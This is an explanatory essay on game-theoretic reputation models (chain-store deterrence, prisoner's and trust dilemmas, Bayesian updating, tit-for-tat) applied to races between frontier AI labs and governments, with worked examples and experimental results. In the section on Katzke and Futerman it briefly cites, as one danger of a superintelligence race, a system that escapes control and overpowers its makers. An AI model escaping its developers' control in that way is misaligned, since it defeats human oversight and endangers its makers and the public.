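# Reputation models of restraint and toughness among AI developers and states

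## What it means to have a reputation in a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In it, a player's reputation is the probability that others assign to that player being of a certain kind, such as cautious or ready to fight at any cost. A reputation model describes how players gain, benefit from and lose reputations. In the early 1980s, economists built such models to explain why a large firm might cut its prices at a loss to frighten off competitors. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that if rivals have even a slight suspicion that the firm enjoys price wars, fighting one is worthwhile for the firm in nearly every encounter of a long series.

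Frontier AI labs and governments face a similar choice. The labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, can push their national industries forward or hold them back. Each can practise restraint, which means giving up speed, deployment or the use of power to lower the danger to others, or it can race. Some also have reason to cultivate toughness, which means harming their own interests by racing or retaliating in order to discourage rivals.

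In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In September Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026).

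Outsiders cannot tell from a lab's statements alone whether it would hold back while a competitor pressed ahead, so they have to judge partly from its conduct. A lab that delays a model this year changes what its audience (rivals, customers, staff, investors, regulators, foreign governments) expects of it next year. A lab that understands this has a second reason to delay, besides the immediate gain in safety.

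### Two games that the race could be

The stage game is the single encounter that players repeat. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), describes one between two countries. Exactly one country will be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people in most or all economic and military work. The first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects precautions. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

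To illustrate the incentives, let A be 10, B be 2, x be 0.25 and c be 1. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Race** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A country earns more by racing whether its rival shows restraint (7 instead of 6) or races (5 instead of 3). Both countries therefore race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues show that it arises whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, that is, when the expected gain from being the only one to accelerate exceeds the loss from the added danger. Here the gain is 2 and the loss is 1.

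If c rises to 3, two restrained countries still earn 6 each, but a lone racer now earns 5, a country that restrains itself while the other races earns 1, and two racers earn 3 each. Each country now does best to restrain itself if the other does, but still does best to race if the other races.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, has this second structure, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the premise used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival has grounds to attack the project before it is finished, a system that escapes control could overpower its makers, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own state. A race with those dangers is worth less to each side than mutual restraint.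 They illustrate this with the following payoffs, listed here with the row player's figure first. (In their printed table, the cells with unequal payoffs match the text only if the column player's figure comes first.)

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs determine how sure a state must be of its rival before restraint is worthwhile. If the rival restrains itself with probability q, restraint earns 10q on average and racing earns 1 + q, so restraint is better once q exceeds one ninth. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that a state needs less confidence when the gap in value between mutual restraint and mutual racing is wider. The same calculation gives a threshold of two thirds in the RAND game with c at 3, while in the prisoner's dilemma no level of confidence is enough.

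Other papers divide along similar lines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between economies as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each side's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula has no term for a disaster, so the incentive to race follows directly from the assumption. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for a trust dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from a game harsher than either. In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 points each and two safe players earn only 1 each, so there is no dilemma. A dilemma appears only when the maximum risk that can accumulate over the whole race exceeds about 13%.

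Several models include both games and show when each arises. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two states either pause or race at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states give catastrophe little weight relative to losing, racing is the only stable outcome, especially if they are nearly evenly matched. This region includes the prisoner's dilemma. When they give catastrophe great weight, both pause unprompted. The model also has a region of trust, where each state would pause if it were sure the other would, and a region where the leader pauses while the trailing state races. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm facing low risk keeps developing whatever its rival does, while a firm facing high risk wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

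Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma thus depends on how bad an uncontrolled system would be compared with what the winner gains. Nobody has measured this, so anyone who uses either label is making an assumption about it.

### Types, and how an act changes a belief

In a trust dilemma, each side must estimate what the other will do, and reputation models base that estimate on types. A player's type is its fixed, private characteristics, such as whether a lab would pause when its tests show danger. A committed type always acts the same way, for example with restraint or with toughness, whatever the immediate payoff. An opportunistic type weighs the advantages and disadvantages of each action and imitates a committed type only while it benefits from doing so. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) note in their survey of the field, *Reputations in Repeated Games*, that modellers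 usually assign most of the probability to a "normal" player with ordinary payoffs and only a small probability to a committed type.

*Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, by Weinstein and Yildiz, shows that any game with committed types and a finite number of rounds is strategically equivalent to one in which players are only unsure of each other's payoffs in the stage game. This weakens the objection that a lab no prize could tempt is a convenient fiction, because a lab committed to restraint can be one that would suffer a loss from racing that outsiders cannot see, such as its best researchers resigning. In the RAND game, a high private estimate of c would not be enough to produce such a player, because once one country accelerates, both bear c whatever the other does, so racing remains the better reply to racing.

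The prior is the probability of a type before observers have seen an act, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior = (prior × chance that a committed type acts this way) ÷ (overall chance that anyone acts this way)

Suppose observers give a lab a 0.30 chance of being committed to restraint, and the lab then publishes a safety policy. Every committed lab would do that, but a policy is easy to publish, so 80% of opportunistic labs would do it too. The overall chance that a lab publishes a policy is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.86. After seeing the policy, observers should put the chance that the lab is committed at 0.30 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.35.

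Now suppose the lab, starting again from 0.30, holds back a finished model for six months. Every committed lab would do this in its position, but only 20% of opportunists would. The overall chance of holding back is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 0.44, so the posterior probability that the lab is committed is 0.30 / 0.44, or about 0.68.

That difference can change what a rival does. In the RAND game with c at 3, a rival restrains itself only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the lab will too. If it expects restraint only from the committed type, it races at a belief of 0.35 and restrains itself at 0.68. Acts that opportunists would take 80% of the time can also raise the belief from 0.30 to above two-thirds, but it takes seven of them, even if opportunists decide afresh each time. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the rival would restrain itself at the prior of 0.30, without any further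 evidence from the lab.

Types pool when they act alike and separate when they act differently. If every opportunist also published a policy, the calculation would be 0.30 ÷ 1.00, and the belief would stay at 0.30. If no opportunist would ever hold back the model, the calculation would be 0.30 ÷ 0.30, and observers would be certain after one such act. The posteriors of 0.35 and 0.68 result from partial imitation. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson describe for a chain store facing one potential competitor after another, the store would at first fight whatever its type, so observers would learn nothing from a fight, but giving in would immediately and permanently reveal weakness. Pooling can therefore benefit an opportunist by preserving its reputation, even though it doesn't improve it.

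In a prisoner's dilemma, a reputation for unconditional restraint does a player little good. A rival certain of meeting restraint earns 7 by racing and 6 by holding back, so it races. A reputation for answering restraint with restraint and racing with racing can help if the game has further rounds. Mailath and Samuelson point out that one of the founding papers on reputation used such a type, a player that copies its opponent's last move.

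### Punishment, signals and binding commitments

The threat of punishment can sustain restraint between players who learn nothing about each other, though from outside this can look just like reputation. Suppose that two countries in a repeated prisoner's dilemma restrain themselves in every round, on the understanding that a single acceleration ends restraint for ever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger, and Abraham and colleagues analyse it under the heading of history and reputation. They find that it can hold if another round is likely enough and mutual restraint brings better returns along the way than mutual racing. But each country in their game knows the other's payoffs from the start, so even a hundred rounds of restraint give it no more reason to think the other is restrained by nature.

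Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach, because the word "reputation" describes an equilibrium and adds nothing to the analysis. Under this approach, if both countries know which round is the last, they will race in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Doubt about types can sustain restraint even when the last round is known, because a player that races early reveals its type.

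A costly signal is an act that requires a greater sacrifice from one type than from another, so it gives observers information about type. Holding back the finished model was such an act. Bayes' rule applies to both signals and reputations, but a signal is a single event, while a reputation is a belief that many events can change. A government that dismantles a data centre has already made the sacrifice, which remains evidence of its type even if the two sides never deal with each other again. An opportunist's reputation depends on later dealings, because the opportunist behaves well out of fear of losing it. Signals matter most between states when one side fears what the other could do with advanced AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes restraint in this situation as a way for the United States to reduce the risk of preventive war.

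A binding commitment changes payoffs and doesn't rely on beliefs about character. In the first table, a penalty of 3 for racing would be enough to make restraint the better choice. If the rival restrained itself, racing would earn 4 and restraint 6. If the rival raced, racing would earn 2 and restraint 3. The bound country would therefore restrain itself whatever its type, and nobody would need to guess which type it was. Its rival would still gain by racing unless the penalty applied to it too. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, binding one side is enough to get the other to restrain itself.

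Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh stakes as large as survival. They look instead to verification, which makes racing visible without changing the payoffs. They also mention a weak form of commitment, the public promise, which overlaps with reputation because the penalty for breaking it is lost credibility. A committed type is a kind of player whose existence others cannot rule out, not a player that has signed an agreement.

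### Why a one-shot race has no room for reputation

RAND's basic game is static. Both countries choose once, simultaneously and with the same information. Neither has a record for the other to examine, and neither will choose again, so they could not act on a changed belief. Adding types would not change this, because each country would act on its prior and could update it only after the last decision. The 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an early formal treatment of AI races, has the same limit. Developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed, so, as Fudenberg and Koh observe, questions of who sees what and when do not arise.

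Katzke and Futerman suggest that trust in a treaty could reinforce itself as states watch each other comply. This is a claim about reputation, and their table can't support it because it doesn't include different types of states, so a state's compliance can't reveal which type it is.

Letting the race unfold over time is also not enough to give firms reputations. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh have two firms adjust their speed continuously while each observes the other's capabilities. But each firm knows what the other wants, and in the equilibria that take up most of the paper, past conduct matters only through the capabilities it has produced, so a firm gets no credit for having held back for years. The final variant of *Racing to Ruin* adds the doubt about a rival's aims that reputation requires, because each firm gives some probability to facing a rival that will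 never stop.

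## How a reputation for toughness deters rivals

A puzzle about chain stores made doubt about a rival's aims central to the theory of reputation. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local challenger decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the challenger enters, the store can share the market or fight a price war that costs them both money. Selten showed that when everyone knows everyone else's payoffs, the store cannot deter challengers in any town by fighting earlier ones, even though that plan seems like common sense.

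### Why the threat is empty when everyone knows the payoffs

In Kreps and Wilson's model, each town has three possible outcomes. In the table below, a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1. The weak incumbent is the opportunistic type, and the tough incumbent, which prefers fighting to sharing the market, is the committed type.

| | Challenger | Weak incumbent | Tough incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
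| **Challenger stays out** | 0 | a | a |
| **Challenger enters, incumbent shares** | b | 0 | −1 |
| **Challenger enters, incumbent fights** | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose every challenger is certain that the incumbent is weak. In the last town, a fight would cost the incumbent 1 and there would be no later challenger to deter, so it shares the market. The last challenger foresees this and enters. Fighting in the second-to-last town would not change this, so the incumbent shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town, as it does to every earlier round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. The incumbent earns 0 in every town, although it would have earned *a* in each if its threat to fight had worked. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a long record of price wars would not help the incumbent, because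 the next challenger would still expect it to share. This is called the chain-store paradox.

If the incumbent faced infinitely many challengers, there would be no last town and the paradox would not arise, but the model would lose most of its predictive power. Milgrom and Roberts show that a patient incumbent could then deter every challenger by threatening to fight, even if everyone knows it is weak. But there is also an equilibrium in which it never fights, and countless others in which it fights in some towns and not in others.

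### How a small doubt makes the threat credible

Kreps and Wilson keep the number of challengers finite and add a small prior probability that the incumbent is tough. Let p be the challengers' current belief that it is tough, and let n be the number of challengers left, including the one now deciding. A challenger that enters expects to gain b minus the chance of a fight, so it enters if that chance is below b.

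With one challenger left, only a tough incumbent would fight. The challenger stays out if p, the chance of a fight, is greater than b.

With two challengers left, a weak incumbent that fights loses 1 now but gains a if the fight keeps the last challenger out. If p is already above b, it fights for certain, because the last challenger's belief stays high enough after a fight to keep it out. If p is below b, the weak incumbent can neither always fight nor always share. If weak incumbents always fought, the last challenger would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the incumbent would have fought for nothing. If they never fought, the last challenger would take a single fight as proof of toughness, and a weak incumbent would gain by fighting.

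It therefore fights with a probability between zero and one, set so that a fight raises the belief to exactly b, where the last challenger is indifferent between entering and staying out. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is p divided by the overall chance of a fight, so that chance must be p/b. The second-to-last challenger stays out if p/b is greater than b, which is the same as p being greater than b².

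Each earlier round adds another factor of b. With n challengers left, the one deciding stays out if p exceeds bⁿ and enters if p is below it. When p is at least bⁿ⁻¹, a weak incumbent would fight for certain. When p is lower, the overall chance of a fight is p/bⁿ⁻¹. Tough incumbents account for p of that, and weak ones supply the rest:

chance that a weak incumbent fights = p(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) ÷ ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹)

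A weak incumbent will randomise only if fighting and sharing give it the same expected payoff. They do because a challenger whose belief is exactly at the threshold stays out with probability 1/a. Fighting lowers the incumbent's immediate payoff by 1, but the incumbent gains a if the next challenger stays out, so its expected gain is a × 1/a, which is also 1.

The table uses b = 0.5, a prior of 0.10 and ten challengers. In it, the incumbent fights every challenger that enters, and the last three challengers all enter.

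| Challengers left | Threshold bⁿ | Belief that the incumbent is tough | Challenger's choice | Chance that a weak incumbent would fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 0.001 to 0.031 | 0.10 | Stays out | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.10 | Stays out | 7/9 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Enters | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Indifferent | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Indifferent | 0 |

The first seven challengers stay out, so there is no fight and the belief that the incumbent is tough stays at 0.10. With three challengers left, that belief is below the threshold of 0.125, so the next challenger enters. A tough incumbent certainly fights and a weak one fights with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3, or 0.40. If the incumbent fights, the belief rises to 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 0.25. If the incumbent shares, the belief drops to zero and the last two challengers enter unopposed.

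A weak incumbent can expect to earn 7a in this game, compared with zero in Selten's version, even though challengers start out 90 percent sure that it is weak. The prior probability that the incumbent is tough matters little. If it were one in a thousand, the incumbent would lose its protection in the last nine towns instead of the last three, however many towns came before. The challenger's prize matters more. With b at 0.9 and the prior still at 0.10, the first of ten challengers would enter, because the probability of toughness needed to deter it would be about 0.35.

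In these figures, later towns count as much as the present one. If the discount factor, the weight on the next round relative to this one, is below 1/(a + 1), a weak incumbent gives in at the first challenge, because even keeping out every later challenger would be worth less to it than what it would lose in one fight. When a is 2, the threshold is one third.

Milgrom and Roberts independently reached the same conclusion by assuming that challengers are uncertain about something different. In their model, an ordinary incumbent always loses money by fighting, but challengers think there is a tiny chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone. They give several reasons a challenger might suspect this. Many people with different preferences make a firm's decisions, so its conduct need not maximise any single set of payoffs. The firm may also be playing a larger game that the challenger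 cannot see.

They also calculate the maximum number of challengers that would test an incumbent that always fights. Suppose a challenger earns 0 in a price war, 1 by sharing the market, and at least 0.75 by staying out. If challengers initially see a one in a thousand chance that the incumbent is committed to fighting, at most 4 will enter, however many there are in total. The limit is 9 if that chance is one in a million, and 14 if it is one in a billion.

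Deterrence can work even on a challenger that knows the incumbent is weak. In an example by Milgrom and Roberts, the first of two challengers knows this, but the incumbent thinks there is only a 50% chance that the second does too. Fighting the first reduces the incumbent's payoff by 0.2 but adds 1 if the second is still unsure, an average gain of 0.3. The first challenger therefore expects a fight and stays out. Similarly, a rival that discovers a lab's real intentions may still have reason to fear it if the lab wants to appear tough to others.

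Kreps and Wilson's result depends on challengers starting with a small doubt about whether the incumbent likes to fight. Game theory doesn't explain where that doubt comes from, or why it should concern a taste for fighting instead of some other quirk. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a modeller could produce almost any behaviour by choosing the right small doubt for players to start with.

### A leading lab in the place of the chain store

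In the AI version of the model, the incumbent is the lab with the best systems, and each town is a market or a generation of systems that another firm could contest. A challenger enters by committing the money and computing power for a frontier system. The leader fights by selling below cost or by rushing out a release it would otherwise have held back. With the numbers above, a leader that secretly wanted to avoid a race could deter seven of ten challengers without racing.

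Visible preparations could strengthen a reputation for toughness. Kreps and Wilson observe that an incumbent's investments, such as spare capacity, can help even if they don't make fighting profitable, as long as they make it possible and perhaps lead challengers to think it more likely to be profitable. A large reserve of chips could serve the same purpose for an AI lab.

The comparison is weak in several ways. One is that few firms can afford to train frontier models, so the leader faces few challengers. With only three challengers and a prior of 0.10, the first would enter, and the leader would have no period of easy deterrence.

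Those firms also return repeatedly. Repetition alone makes no difference, since Kreps and Wilson find the same equilibrium whether the incumbent meets ten challengers once each or one challenger ten times, as long as it knows the challenger's payoffs. But a leading lab does not know how much loss a rival's investors will accept, or whether the rival would continue regardless of its losses. A rival that expects to return has reason to exploit that uncertainty.

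Unlike the towns, the rounds of an AI race are not separate. Once a challenger enters, it stays, earns revenue and learns to build better models, so the leader's response today changes both its reputation and its future payoffs.

A fight may also reveal less about an AI lab than about a store. A price war is informative because a weak store would rather avoid one. But a lab might accelerate its research even without a rival, because doing so can improve its own products. If tough and weak labs would both accelerate anyway, challengers can't use acceleration to tell them apart, and they learn little about what the leader would do if fighting required a real sacrifice. An accelerated release could reveal more if the lab gave up something valuable for it, such as months of safety testing, but outsiders would then bear some of the risk.

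### When both sides may be tough

Kreps and Wilson also analyse a single challenger that returns repeatedly and may itself be tough, meaning that it gains from entering even if the incumbent fights. In this case, a challenger that stays out reveals that it is weak, as does an incumbent that shares the market. A weak player on either side may therefore keep fighting in the hope that the other gives in first. The result is a war of attrition, in which both sides take losses until one gives in and the other wins.

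Their simplest version is set in continuous time. While the fight lasts, a weak incumbent loses 1 per unit of time and a weak challenger loses 1 − b. If the challenger gives in with time t remaining, the incumbent gains a × t. If the incumbent gives in, the challenger gains b × t. In equilibrium, each weak player's expected gain from holding on a little longer, in case the opponent quits, equals the loss from fighting for that time. The challenger therefore quits at a rate of 1/(a × t), and the incumbent at a rate of (1 − b)/(b × t).

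If a = 2, b = 0.5 and ten units of time remain, these rates are 5% and 10% per unit. As the fight continues, each side becomes more convinced that the other is tough, because a weak opponent would probably have quit by now.

The contest is even only if both beliefs would reach certainty at the same moment. If p is the believed probability that the incumbent is tough and q is the same for the challenger, this requires q = p^(b/(a(1 − b))), which for these numbers is the square root of p. An incumbent believed to be tough with probability 0.10 is therefore evenly matched with a challenger believed to be tough with probability of about 0.32.

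If the challenger might also be tough, with a probability of only 0.10, it gives in immediately with a probability of about 0.68, and otherwise the war begins. The incumbent can then expect to gain about 13.7, compared with 20 if it knew the challenger was weak. This one-in-ten doubt therefore reduces the value of the incumbent's reputation by almost a third. Once the war begins, a weak player on either side expects to gain nothing, since the expected losses from fighting equal the expected prize. With these numbers, the war can last until 90% of the available time has passed.

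In 2000, Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul found a similar war of attrition in bargaining, where each side may be of a type that never lowers its demand. Milgrom and Roberts give a business example, the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, where Maxwell House was already selling. They suggest that these wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City, and that the two-sided model comes close to describing how the two brands behaved.

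Such a war can break out only if both sides expect later encounters in which a reputation would help them. Kreps and Wilson find that if a series of challengers share the same unknown payoffs but each has only one chance to enter, a weak first challenger will nearly always stay out, because it would gain little by pretending to be tough. Two leading labs that compete with every new generation of models are more like a challenger that can enter repeatedly. Each could continue a race that both would prefer to end, because the first to slow down would reveal that it could not bear the losses.

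### What players did in the laboratory

Experimenters can assign types to players and control what each one sees, which nobody can do with real companies. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game with the same logic as the chain-store game. In each of eight rounds, a lender chose whether to lend, and a borrower then chose whether to repay. Each borrower had a small chance of being assigned payoffs that favoured repayment, but most earned more by defaulting. The model predicts that borrowers who gain from defaulting will repay early on and default increasingly often towards the end.

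After many repetitions of the game, play roughly followed this pattern, except that borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders added a "homemade" probability of 0.17 to the chance of meeting a borrower who preferred to repay. In the chain-store example, the same addition would raise the prior from 0.10 to 0.27, and nine of the ten challengers would stay out instead of seven.

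In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the chain-store game with one incumbent facing a different challenger in each of eight periods. Weak incumbents often fought all the early challengers, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no tough incumbents. They may have hoped that challengers would still suspect them of being tough. But the data contradicted several predictions of the Kreps–Wilson equilibrium and differed in important ways from the predictions of more general models of the same family.

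If defenders fight to build a reputation that deters later challengers, they should fight more often when more challengers are still to come. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, tested this at Princeton University by having each defender face either four or eight challengers. One defender in three was committed to fighting. An uncommitted defender earned 300 points if the challenger stayed out, 160 for giving in to a challenge and 70 for fighting it. Every group played its sequence four times.

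In the equilibrium for these payoffs, the first three challengers in the eight-challenger version should stay out, and uncommitted defenders should be ready to fight all three. After that, 36% of challengers should enter if the defender has never given in. In the four-challenger version, 36% should enter from the start. The defender loses 90 points by fighting and gains 140 when a challenger stays out, so by the 1/a rule, indifferent challengers should stay out 90/140 of the time, or 64%.

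In practice, more than 80% of first challengers entered in the short game, and the vast majority also entered in the long one, where the theory predicted that none would. Most uncommitted defenders gave in to the first challenger in both versions. Those facing eight challengers fought the first one 24 percentage points less often than those facing four, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Defenders in the long game fought early challengers more as they gained experience, but by the fourth repetition they still gave in to the first about half the time. Towards the end of a sequence, many fought for too long, continuing until the second-to-last round, when there was little left to protect.

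Deterrence still worked, in that challengers entered more often against defenders who had given in before. Defenders who fought the first challenger earned less in that round but more in later ones. They probably didn't fight for its own sake, because in a separate experiment with only one round, uncommitted defenders chose to fight just 8% of the time. Defenders evidently cared whether they would face more challengers, but doubling the number still to come did not make them fight more. The exact threshold bⁿ is therefore a poor guide to what a lab's or government's rivals will do, though the link between giving in and inviting challenges held up.

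The averages also don't show how much people differed. Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation, and several explained afterwards that they had just taken the option worth 160 points each time. Others seemed to dislike looking weak while anyone was watching. Tingley and Walter think challengers may have anticipated such differences. If so, entering early was a reasonable gamble that the defender would back down. Some challengers may also have entered early out of resentment, since a challenger that stayed out earned 95 points while the defender earned 300.

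It is uncertain how much this carries over to real markets. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) argue that the extreme simplicity of the choices in the experiment by Jung and colleagues severely limits what it can show about them. They also describe a classroom experiment with several markets in which incumbents only sometimes achieved a monopoly, and conclude that no experimental design yet reliably produces predatory pricing. Real firms can cut prices by any amount, and AI developers can speed up a little or a lot. Kreps and Wilson note that types may separate when players have a range of actions. A tough incumbent might then fight harder than a weak one would find worthwhile, and the weak incumbent could no longer deter rivals by imitating it.

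## How a reputation for restraint earns trust

A restrained lab wants its rival to hold back too, whereas a chain store wants its challengers to stay away. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, two players with ordinary payoffs race in every round, yet people in experiments often cooperate for a while. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explained this in the same way as the chain-store paradox, by giving one player a small chance of being committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's last move.

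### Restraint when the last round is known

Suppose that lab A and lab B play RAND's prisoner's dilemma many times. B is an ordinary lab, and A knows it. A is probably an opportunist, but B assigns probability p to A being committed to tit-for-tat. Subtracting 5 from every payoff in the RAND table puts the game on the scale that Kreps and colleagues use. Each lab then earns 0 if both race and 1 if both show restraint. If only one races, it earns 2 and the other loses 2.

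In the last round, racing pays better whatever the other lab does, so B races and so does an opportunistic A.

With two rounds left, an opportunistic A still races, because B will race in the last round anyway. But B now has a reason to hold back. If both labs have held back so far and A follows tit-for-tat, holding back earns B 1 now and 2 in the last round, when B races against a restrained A. If A is an opportunist, holding back loses B 2. Racing immediately would earn B 2 against tit-for-tat and nothing afterwards. Holding back is therefore better if 3p − 2(1 − p) is greater than 2p, which is true when p is above two thirds.

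With three rounds left, an opportunistic A also has a reason to hold back. Racing now would earn it at most 2, and nothing afterwards, because B would know its type. Holding back earns it 1, and if B holds back again in the next round, A can earn 2 more by racing then. A therefore imitates tit-for-tat at least some of the time, which makes holding back safer for B. The value of p above which B is sure to hold back falls from 0.67 to 4/7, or about 0.57.

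In longer games, much smaller probabilities are enough. Kreps and colleagues compare what A could gain by racing with the least it could earn by continuing to imitate tit-for-tat, without solving the games exactly. B can always hold back until A first races and then race in every later round. With n rounds left, this guarantees B roughly p × n, minus a fixed loss for the one round in which A races and B does not. By copying B's moves, A can earn nearly as much as B, which for large n is more than the one-time gain of 2 from racing. With the RAND payoffs, both labs restrain themselves as long as more than 12/p + 3 rounds remain, provided they don't settle on an equilibrium when another would be better for both. This threshold is 123 rounds if p is 0.10 and 43 if p is 0.30.

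No AI race will have 123 generations of models, but the formula greatly overstates how early cooperation breaks down. If B is certain that A follows tit-for-tat, B will race only in the last round, yet Kreps and colleagues calculate that, in an example with other payoffs, the formula still allows for racing in the last ten. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in the laboratory and found that it appeared to predict play well.

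The effect of reputation also depends on what B suspects about A. Suppose B suspects instead that A has the payoffs of a trust dilemma, and so prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. If A knows that B is an ordinary lab, this suspicion does not sustain restraint. A will race in the last round even if it has those payoffs, because B will, and restraint unravels from there as before. If each lab has this suspicion about the other, they can cooperate for a long time, but they can also race throughout. A lab that wants a rival to hold back therefore gains more from a reputation for reciprocating than from a reputation for fearing catastrophe.

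Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which A shows restraint even though B knows that A is an opportunist. A isn't sure that B knows, so it imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B. B acts as if deceived because it also benefits from the restraint.

### How long an audience can stay unconvinced

Many of the people a lab deals with, such as customers and recruits, make one decision about it and rely on its record with others. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989) analyzes such audiences. In its model, a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and can see all earlier play. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. Fudenberg and Levine proved that a patient enough player will then earn nearly as much in any equilibrium as if it had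 really made that commitment.

Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a firm that chooses high or low effort while each customer chooses a customised or a standard product. The firm could be an AI lab deciding whether to test its models thoroughly, and the customers could be businesses deciding whether to build their operations around those models.

| Lab's payoff | Client relies on the lab | Client is cautious |
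|---|---|---|
| **Tests thoroughly** | 2 | 0 |
| **Cuts corners** | 3 | 1 |

In a single encounter, the lab cuts corners, the client is cautious, and the lab earns 1. Suppose instead that there are many clients, each of whom will rely on the lab only if the chance of thorough testing is at least 0.8. They initially believe there is a 0.05 probability that the lab is committed to thorough testing.

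Whenever the lab tests thoroughly after a client put the chance of this below 0.8, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief that the lab is committed by more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. That belief can never exceed 1, so such surprises must run out. If there are T of them, 0.05 × 1.25ᵀ cannot be greater than 1. In general:

maximum number of unconvinced rounds = ln(prior) ÷ ln(belief needed)

The result here is 13.4, so clients can stay unconvinced in at most 13 rounds, however long the game lasts. A prior one-tenth as large would raise the limit only to 23. With the original prior, the limit would rise to 28 if clients needed to be 90% sure instead of 80%. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, points out that clients may come to rely on the lab without ever learning its type, because they need only learn to expect thorough testing.

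For a lab that always tests thoroughly, the worst case is that all 13 rounds come at the start. The formula in *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) then weights the fully trusted payoff by the discount factor to the power of 13. With a discount factor of 0.99, that weight is 0.88, and the lab is guaranteed an average of at least 1.75 per round. With a discount factor of 0.90, the weight is 0.25 and the guarantee is only 0.51. The lab could earn at least 1 by always cutting corners, so the guarantee is useful only if the discount factor is above about 0.95. A lab that sees a one in ten chance that each round will be its last has a discount factor of at most 0.90, even if it values future earnings as much as present ones.

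### When the audience has plans of its own

A rival lab or a foreign government will take part in later rounds, so it has to consider how its response today will affect them. Even if it is certain that the other side will show restraint, it may be afraid to show restraint in return.

Mailath and Samuelson demonstrate this with an example adapted from a 1993 paper by the economist Klaus Schmidt. If a leader shows restraint and a follower trusts it, both earn 10. If the follower hedges instead, it earns 9 and the leader loses, say, 4. The follower thinks the leader is ordinary with probability 0.8 and always restrained with probability 0.1. It assigns the remaining 0.1 to a leader that shows restraint only while the follower keeps to its established pattern, and punishes any change.

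In one equilibrium, that pattern is to hedge in every second round, which earns the follower 9.5 on average. If it stopped hedging, it would expect at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1, or 9.1, so it continues. The leader earns an average of 3 instead of 10, although it shows restraint in every round and the follower knows that it will. More restraint cannot remove the follower's fear, because the follower fears how the leader would react to something the follower never does. A government could similarly be sure that its rival will hold back under present conditions, yet keep an accelerated programme in reserve because it doesn't know how the rival would react to the programme's closure.

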